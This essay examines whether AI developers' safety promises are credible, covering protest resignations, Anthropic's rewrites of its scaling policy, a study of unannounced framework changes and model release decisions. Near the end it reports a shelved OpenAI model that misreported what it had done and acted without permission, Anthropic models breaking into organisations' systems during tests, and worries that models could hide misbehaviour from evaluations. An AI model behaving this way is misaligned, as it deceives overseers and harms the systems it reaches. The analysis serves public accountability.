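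Experiments on ordinary jobs suggest that such messages can save an employer money. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, hired people for short jobs on two online labour markets and told a random selection of them about the employer's social responsibility. Those workers were willing to work for less, and the best performers gave up the most pay. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real firm and varied its job advertisements. Describing the work as socially oriented attracted 25 percent more applicants, about as many as a 36 percent rise in pay would have.

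AI researchers earn far more than these workers and can ask friends what a company is like inside, so the numbers don't apply to them. If the effect still runs in the same direction, a developer gains from a safety promise as soon as good people accept a job, and it keeps that gain if it later breaks the promise. Careless developers then have more reason to promise. In the earlier example of tying hands, being believed was worth 30 to a developer, so a penalty above 30 deterred careless developers. If cheaper recruitment is worth another 20, the penalty has to exceed 50.

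Staff who feel misled can impose part of that penalty by leaving. *Scrooge Posing as Mother Teresa* (Scheidler, Edinger-Schons and colleagues, 2019) studied companies that do more for outside causes than for their own employees. In a survey of 3,410 employees in various industries, this imbalance went with a stronger sense that the company was hypocritical, which went with emotional exhaustion and an intention to quit. People who say they will quit often stay, so the study also examined actual turnover, using 1,902 observations of companies from existing data. Turnover was higher where the imbalance was larger.

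Neither study was an experiment, so exhaustion may have led employees to judge their employer more harshly. The hypocrisy they studied also involved neglecting staff rather than breaking a promise about safety. The Superalignment team experienced some of both, because OpenAI told the public it was giving the team a generous amount of compute while turning down the researchers' requests for it. At least six other safety researchers left OpenAI in the months before May 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly.

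### What it cost to speak

A researcher who resigns in protest sends a costly signal, since leaving means giving up salary, influence and often unvested shares. Until May 2024, researchers who left OpenAI in protest also risked losing equity they had already earned if they explained why. Departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their equity, as could those who signed and later criticised OpenAI or even acknowledged that the clause existed. The people who told Kahn about the missing compute insisted on anonymity, some because they feared losing their equity.

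Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. That makes his departure one of the clearest costly signals in the industry's history. It is harder to tell how much Leike gave up by resigning, because a leading researcher has plenty of offers, and he joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company released most former employees from the agreements that month. But a threat can deter criticism even if nobody carries it out. For somebody with $1 million in shares, a 5 percent chance of losing them over one critical post is an expected loss of $50,000.

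The agreements also made it harder for outsiders to interpret former employees' silence. People who left contented and people who left alarmed had the same reason to say nothing, so the lack of complaints was very weak evidence that all was well. Outsiders could have allowed for this if they had known about the clause, but the ban on mentioning it kept most of them from finding out.

### The exits and letters of 2026

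Former staff spoke much more freely in 2026. In one week of February, Scripps News reported two resignations. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would reward the company for making users dependent. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to make sure an organisation acted on its principles. Only Sharma's complaint has much bearing on promises about catastrophic risk.

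Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September had a far larger effect. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and, NDTV reported, left before his equity had vested. Within days, Amodei and Altman were both calling for a slower pace of development. His departure was not the only cause, since the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people that summer, but thezvi calls it the tipping point, after which others found it easier to say what they already thought.

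David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI that autumn, had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches during his three and a half years there. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted companies to hire such people, and to wait for better science before building much more capable systems. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of his criticism "substantial and correct", while another employee defended the company's habit of releasing models and learning from their use.

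Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change but that the company's speed made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Readers of OpenAI's safety reports learned from his resignation that the person in charge of writing them considered the company's precautions inadequate. Robinson was the main author of the report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, and thezvi argues that an attentive reader could already have seen serious problems in it.

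Open letters, such as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 2026, let people speak without resigning. Signing takes less sacrifice than quitting, so each signature is weaker evidence than a resignation, but a letter can show how widely a worry has spread among people who would never quit over it. Fear of the employer still affects who signs. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to stop punishing staff who raise concerns. All four signatories then working at OpenAI signed anonymously.

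A long list of signatures is not always good evidence about safety. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Microsoft had offered to hire them, so they risked little, and many stood to gain from a planned sale of shares.

### Counting the people who stay

People who leave in protest are an unrepresentative sample of those who know the facts. They may already have been more worried, or have had savings or another job to go to. Anyone who hears only from them will think things are worse than they are, and needs to know how many equally informed colleagues stayed.

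Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each have 100 safety staff. In a given year, each employee has a 1 percent chance of resigning in protest at the careful company and a 5 percent chance at the careless one. The chance that at least one person resigns in protest that year is 63 percent at the careful company and 99 percent at the careless one, so news that somebody has quit does little to show which kind of company they left. The number of resignations is more informative. Exactly one in the year is about 12 times as likely at the careful company, while exactly five are about 62 times as likely at the careless one.

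This calculation treats each decision as independent, but departures tend to cluster. A colleague's exit may persuade others to follow, or a single dispute may drive out a whole team, so five resignations in a month can be much weaker evidence than five independent ones. Dismissals should be counted separately, because an employee who is fired has not chosen to give up the job. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the week that Robinson left.

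Staying is also ambiguous, because an employee may think the company is careful, want the money, or believe that a worried person does more good inside. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who remained at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, an estimate that Wang and Soni compared to Coxon's view. Hubinger and Coxon drew opposite conclusions about whether to keep working there, so counting who stayed would not have shown how much they agreed about the danger.

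## Anthropic's promise to pause, and how safety frameworks are rewritten

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind. No other developer had published a safety framework at the time, and eleven later did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer promised a pause, which had been the policy's best-known commitment. Jacob Coxon left the company that September.

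### The promise of September 2023

The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic rated its models at the time ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

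Each level required its own safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights. It could release the model only if experts had tried to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed.

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and whenever their effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger a warning about a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. Since this margin was larger than the gap between tests, a model that narrowly avoided a warning in one test should not have become dangerous before the next.

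Anthropic promised that if a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, it would stop training and investigate. It could resume if it found that the test had been too cautious, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy. Otherwise training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prepared for the British government, called the pause perhaps the most notable part of a policy that the company was adopting "unilaterally".

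In a footnote, Anthropic also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and said it would consult governments before using this exception.

The company could, however, amend the policy, so in effect it had promised either to pause or to change the policy first. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic had set up to hold itself accountable, but nobody outside had a say.

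### Three revisions before the pause disappeared

| Version | Change that bears on the promise |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Interim measures may stand in for missing ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
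| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what rivals do |

Anthropic presented version 2.0 as more flexible but said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted some lapses on its page of policy updates (2026). For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders could hardly have discovered these lapses themselves. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work.

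It did not mention every change. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy could now approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers rewrite their frameworks, counts this as an unannounced weakening of the pause. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic kept a separate promise to pause training if a model came to need stronger security than the company had. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate measures.

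The exception concerning rivals also became broader. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how version 2.0 replaced the "extreme emergency" of 2023 with a much more ordinary situation. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would also argue for regulation to the American government. This exception too was in a footnote, and many readers still believed that the pause was unconditional.

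### The safety level that Anthropic had not defined

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, including both the dangerous capabilities and the tests that would give warning of them, before training an ASL-3 model. It repeated in its announcement that year that it would write the ASL-4 safety measures before reaching ASL-3.

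On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not done this. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later version had changed what the levels meant. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete reported this but pointed out that the warning tests were still missing. It also clarified that a marked-up copy linked from Anthropic's website did discuss the change.

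Strictly, Anthropic did not break the promise in May, because it had withdrawn the promise on 31 March. Anthropic explains in the changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Its website summary of the same revision omits the withdrawal and mentions only the replacement, a commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

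The reason may be sound, but Anthropic acted on it less than two months before it would have had to keep the promise. In the same month as the release, it also removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to cover. It argued that the danger required many people to gain access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Both changes loosened the policy's requirements shortly before Anthropic had to meet them.

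Anthropic did keep the more important commitment. It had ASL-3 safeguards running when it released the model, as a precaution, without proof that the model needed them. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic later judged the costs reasonable.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic commits to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The commitments include keeping its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic moved more demanding measures, such as security against state-backed thieves, to the recommendations, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

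Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. It had found the danger thresholds hard to apply, because its models passed most quick biology tests but passing did not prove that they could help a novice. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models existed by the time the trials finished. Politicians in Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

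Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it wanted to prepare for it.

Suppose four developers are each about to train a dangerous model. Three have weak safeguards and a 10 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe, while the fourth has good safeguards and a 2 percent chance. If all four go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28.6 percent. If the careful developer pauses, it falls only to 27.1 percent. But if the other three lose the benefit of the careful developer's research and their risk rises to 11 percent each, the total becomes 29.5 percent, which is higher than if no one had paused.

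This argument holds only if the developer that pauses is much safer than the rest. If the fourth developer also had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, its pause would cut the total risk from 34.4 percent to 27.1 percent, or to 29.5 percent if the others became less safe in its absence. Anthropic's 2023 promise applied when its own safeguards were not ready, which is when it would have been least able to claim to be much safer than its rivals.

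The calculation also leaves out how others might respond to a pause. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act on the coordination problem the company describes. They doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would have the same effect.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to find or declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's justifications for the change. The argument is candid, but it implies that outsiders should have been more sceptical of earlier statements that a model was below a threshold.

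Anthropic made such a statement two weeks before it dropped the pause. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a higher one and no longer required the explanation. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had separately promised, so readers got some of the analysis.

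### Was the promise ever informative?

Critics could say that a promise never carried any information if the company dropped it once it became a constraint. The timing in 2025 and 2026 gives this view some support, as do comments from some of Anthropic's own people. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive had told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

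Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had anticipated the objection. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post giving his personal views, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. One reader replied in the comments that an earlier statement about if-then commitments had said "we will delay", and that it would be odd to read this as having an unstated condition about what others did.

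The earlier example of tying hands shows why the power to revise a promise matters. Being believed was worth 30 to a developer, and everyone thought the dangerous model had a 10 percent chance of arriving. If it arrived, a careless developer would lose 100 by keeping the promise and a careful one would lose 10. A penalty of 120 for breaking the promise would make even the careless developer keep it.

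Now suppose that either developer can rewrite the promise just before it falls due, losing 20 through criticism and reduced trust. The careless developer gains 30 by making the promise and plans to rewrite it if the danger arrives, for an average loss of only 2. It never faces the penalty of 120. Listeners who rely on that penalty are overestimating their protection, because a developer can escape the promise by losing only 20.

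In this version of the example, a rewrite shows that a developer is careless, since a careful one would lose 10 by keeping its promise and 20 by rewriting it. Critics can read Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite this way. Anthropic's answer amounts to saying that the figure of 10 is wrong. If rivals carry on, even a careful developer might lose 80 by pausing, because it would fall behind and lose its influence. Both kinds of developer would then rewrite the promise, and a listener could not tell from the rewrite which kind they were dealing with.

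On either account, listeners could learn little from the 2023 promise about what Anthropic would do once a pause became very expensive. The promise did give them reason to expect moderately expensive safeguards, though not a long halt while rivals moved ahead. A developer in the example keeps any promise that costs less than 20, and Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards, which it says the policy prompted it to do.

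A developer also faces less backlash for withdrawing a promise that few people believed, because those who never believed it have no reason to feel betrayed. Williams and Freund were less troubled than others partly because they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. In the comments on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about trust in the company, readers argued over whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, had ever given the policy any credence.

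Williams and Freund nevertheless took a fairly favourable view. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They also thought this better than invoking the footnote about rivals, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk. They still wanted more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

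In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had announced that it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch ambitious security research projects and required only that it start them. The Risk Reports go further than system cards because Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Version 3.0 of its policy required outside experts to review a report only if it covered a model that could dramatically speed up research and if the public version left out important information. Anthropic decided whether the model was that capable, and only its chief executive, the official in charge of the policy, the board or the Trust could judge that the omissions were important. Since version 3.2, which took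 effect in April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review itself and has the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

In version 3.1 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Every developer has that freedom, so readers learned nothing new from the sentence. But a company may still stop without having promised to, and Anthropic did delay the training of its next model in November 2026.

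### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that, as Zhu describes it, says the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI announced the clause in its list of changes. Google DeepMind's framework also began to allow the company, when deciding whether to release a model, to consider how much risk the model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose.

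A clause like OpenAI's lets a developer start with strong safeguards and lower them later. One careless release can then free every other developer with such a clause from its promises. If a second developer weakens its safeguards in response, a third can point to two examples. Stelling and colleagues, whose scores for twelve frameworks appeared earlier, warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. A developer that uses the clause must also judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, although it can't inspect most of them and would benefit from finding them weak.

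Anthropic now starts from the other end, with a lower level of safeguards that it promises to raise in certain conditions:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safety and delay until it can.
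- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These conditions will seldom be met. Amodei himself estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is unlikely. The second condition requires evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so one secretive company is enough to prevent the promise from taking effect. If there were five such competitors, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of being able to provide the evidence, the chance that all five could do so would be only about 33 percent.

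This kind of promise can still help developers that would all prefer to slow down together, if they can check each other's conduct. But Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply. It has kept the approach, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

### How often developers announce what they change

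Anthropic is not the only developer to have loosened its framework. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. He compared 12 pairs of successive versions and defined a commitment as any statement that the developer will or may do something. The pairs contained 710 instances of a commitment.

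He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer must disclose or what follows from a result. He then classified each change by how the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, described it. He called a change "announced" if the account showed that this commitment had changed and in which direction. He called it "partially announced" if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or the substance, and "silent" otherwise.

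The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify, and Zhu calculates it in two ways:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Developers had published accounts of eight of the revisions he compared. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. They did not fully announce 64 percent of the changes (the strict rate) and did not mention 30 percent (the lenient rate).

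| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened or removed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
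| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

Microsoft and Google DeepMind each announced a change to their frameworks only in part. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, it described this as "adjusting the update cadence", without saying that the discussions could become half as frequent. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI progress at around twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. It removed the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

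Some developers announced important changes. Meta's framework used to rule out releasing a model rated "High". It now allows release if there is strong evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, and Meta states this change plainly in its changelog. OpenAI listed twelve changes but did not mention that it had replaced a commitment to enable outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside testing.

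Longer explanations of changes were not more complete. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, but it did not mention, or only partially announced, 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, it did not say that the company had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

The only reliable remedy Zhu found was a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for several revisions, though not for version 3.0. Anthropic said version 3.1 made two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. Readers could identify two of the five only from the redline, and even the redline did not state whether those two strengthened or weakened the policy.

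### What the figures can bear

Zhu found that 75 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to 48 percent if the 173 commitments that developers added are also counted as changes. The earlier versions contained roughly 540 commitments, counting each one again at every revision. Developers left about 230 of these materially unchanged and strengthened fewer than 80. They weakened, removed or relocated about 230 others.

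Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70 percent. Developers that promised the most also tend to look worst in a raw count of weakenings. The early versions of Anthropic's framework contained about 70 commitments each, while a company with a short, vague framework has much less to weaken.

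Developers did not fully announce 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, so developers were hardly more likely to leave out a weakening altogether, but they described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be keen to describe what is new.

The study's greatest weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Claude assisted him with the first pass, and he decided the disputed cases himself. He then had versions of Claude repeat the coding. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 cases and agreed closely with him on which changes were material, but much less on which were announced. Their agreement with him on announcements scored 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores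 are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. All the models come from Anthropic, so any bias in how Claude reads such documents, including Anthropic's own, could affect every check.

Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced, which affects the strict rate. But when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Counting each section of a framework once, however many commitments changed in it, lowers the strict rate to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

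The rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. In June 2026 it replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in a standard test with a general description of acceptable risk. If all 88 of xAI's changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent. Zhu has no figures from other regulated industries, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually poor at explaining their revisions.

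### Frameworks that were vague to begin with

A reader can tell that a commitment has been weakened only if the original was clear. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks commit developers to little that an outsider could hold them to. Anthropic scored highest and Cohere lowest, and the median score was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54 percent, so companies could improve substantially without inventing new methods.

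Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. If a company had written down a maximum probability of a given harm, readers could see when it raised the figure, but a company that promises to avoid "severe" risk can become more permissive without changing the text. Zhu's method would also miss this kind of loosening. Stelling and colleagues score what the documents contain rather than what companies do, so a low score does not show that a company is careless.

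The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reached a similar conclusion in its latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), no company earned more than a C+, and the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". Each grade combines many aspects of a company's conduct, so Zhu's list is more useful for finding out which promises changed. The institute also wants stricter rules for AI, which is a reason to check its judgements against the documents.

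### Telling learning from retreat

The best defence of these revisions is that nobody could have written a good framework in 2023. Language models were then mostly chatbots, and by 2026 they could browse the web, write and run programs and carry out long tasks. Anthropic had said from the start that it would update its policy. Some of its early rules now look mistaken, such as requiring the full ASL-3 safeguards for models with a modest ability to act independently. A company that could never correct such a rule would waste effort on the wrong dangers, and might be reluctant to write specific rules at all.

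If developers were only correcting honest mistakes, though, some rules would turn out too lax and others too strict, and one would expect revisions to strengthen commitments about as often as they weakened them. The lopsided record suggests that developers either wrote overcautious first drafts or retreated when their promises became burdensome. Either way, it is better to treat a commitment in a framework as a current plan than as a lasting promise, since on Zhu's count it had about a 43 percent chance of being weaker, gone or moved elsewhere after the next revision.

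When a developer revises its framework, readers can ask whether the stated reason is new. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how ambiguous its biology tests would become, so that reason reflects something it learned later. But it already knew then that rivals might be less careful, and had said in a footnote that it would not use this as an excuse. Its position on rivals changed mainly because it reconsidered, or because the political support it had hoped for did not arrive.

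Readers also need the list Zhu recommends, which would show every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the developer's commitments. European and Californian rules already require developers to explain their revisions, but a general explanation can satisfy those rules. Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 shows why a list matters, since the company's website described the new commitment and mentioned the old one only in the fine print.

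Finally, it matters whether a developer loosened a rule before or after it knew that a model might break it. A developer could settle this by promising that any loosening will apply only after a long notice period, such as a year. In the example above, the careless developer would then have to decide whether to rewrite its promise before knowing whether the dangerous model would arrive. It would lose 20 for certain by rewriting the promise. By keeping it, the developer would have a one in ten chance of losing 100, an average loss of 10. It would therefore keep the promise unless it came to think that the chance of the dangerous model arriving was above 20 percent.

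## Statements that a model is safe to release, compared with what later came out

Developers apply their frameworks whenever they decide whether to release a model, and they usually conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. That conclusion is informative only if they sometimes reach a different one. Since May 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have several times restricted a model, held one back or published an unfavourable judgement of their own work.

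### Models that developers restricted or held back

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. That July, OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, to run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Sam Altman said, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model in August.

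In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, because the model could exploit security flaws as well as find them (MacRumors, 2026). Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model was "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin", but also that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of the card, describes this as a paradox. Both statements can be true, because harm depends on what a model can do as well as on how often it misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does five times as much damage each time, the expected harm is two and a half times as large.

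On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said of GPT-6 Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026): "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same post, OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It began releasing Astra two days later, but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

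The "Critical" rating affected Astra's safeguards, its release date and who could use its strongest abilities, but it cast little doubt on whether OpenAI would release the model. OpenAI had already said in August that it eventually would, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The public could therefore learn more from the rating than from the final verdict, which people had reason to expect whatever the results of the remaining tests.

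On 28 September, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and that it carried on with tasks without asking permission.

Altman described the decision to shelve the model as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. That makes the decision weaker evidence of care, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work and a careless developer might have shelved it too. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which was less than a month old, and hoped to train later models from the same base. But the decision did put OpenAI at some competitive disadvantage to Anthropic, which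 had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier.

A company may keep a model to itself for reasons unrelated to safety. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic revealed an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2. Anthropic rates it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, and plans to use it only internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi suggests that it may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors.

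### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against what their makers intended. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 called it "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview".

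Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, assessed the risk as "low rather than very low" because of "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". On 30 July, the company had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The rating was still "low" on 22 September, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

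So Anthropic does revise the rating in response to bad news. But the tests in question dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026), and Anthropic was still publishing a rating of "very low" in late July. The rating depended on what the company had found out, which lagged behind what its models had done.

A year or two of events is too little to check whether a model's risk was "very low". Even a model with a 2 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, a risk few people would call very low, would have a 98 percent chance of getting through its first year without one. Readers therefore have to judge the argument behind the rating.

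In August, Anthropic argued that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. It also argued that a severe tendency to misbehave in many situations would very probably have shown up already, and that Anthropic would probably contain the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. thezvi accepted the "low" rating but pointed out that the evidence about hiding comes from tests, and a model good at hiding could do well on those too. Anthropic acknowledged that if it is wrong about hiding, many of its other claims also fail.

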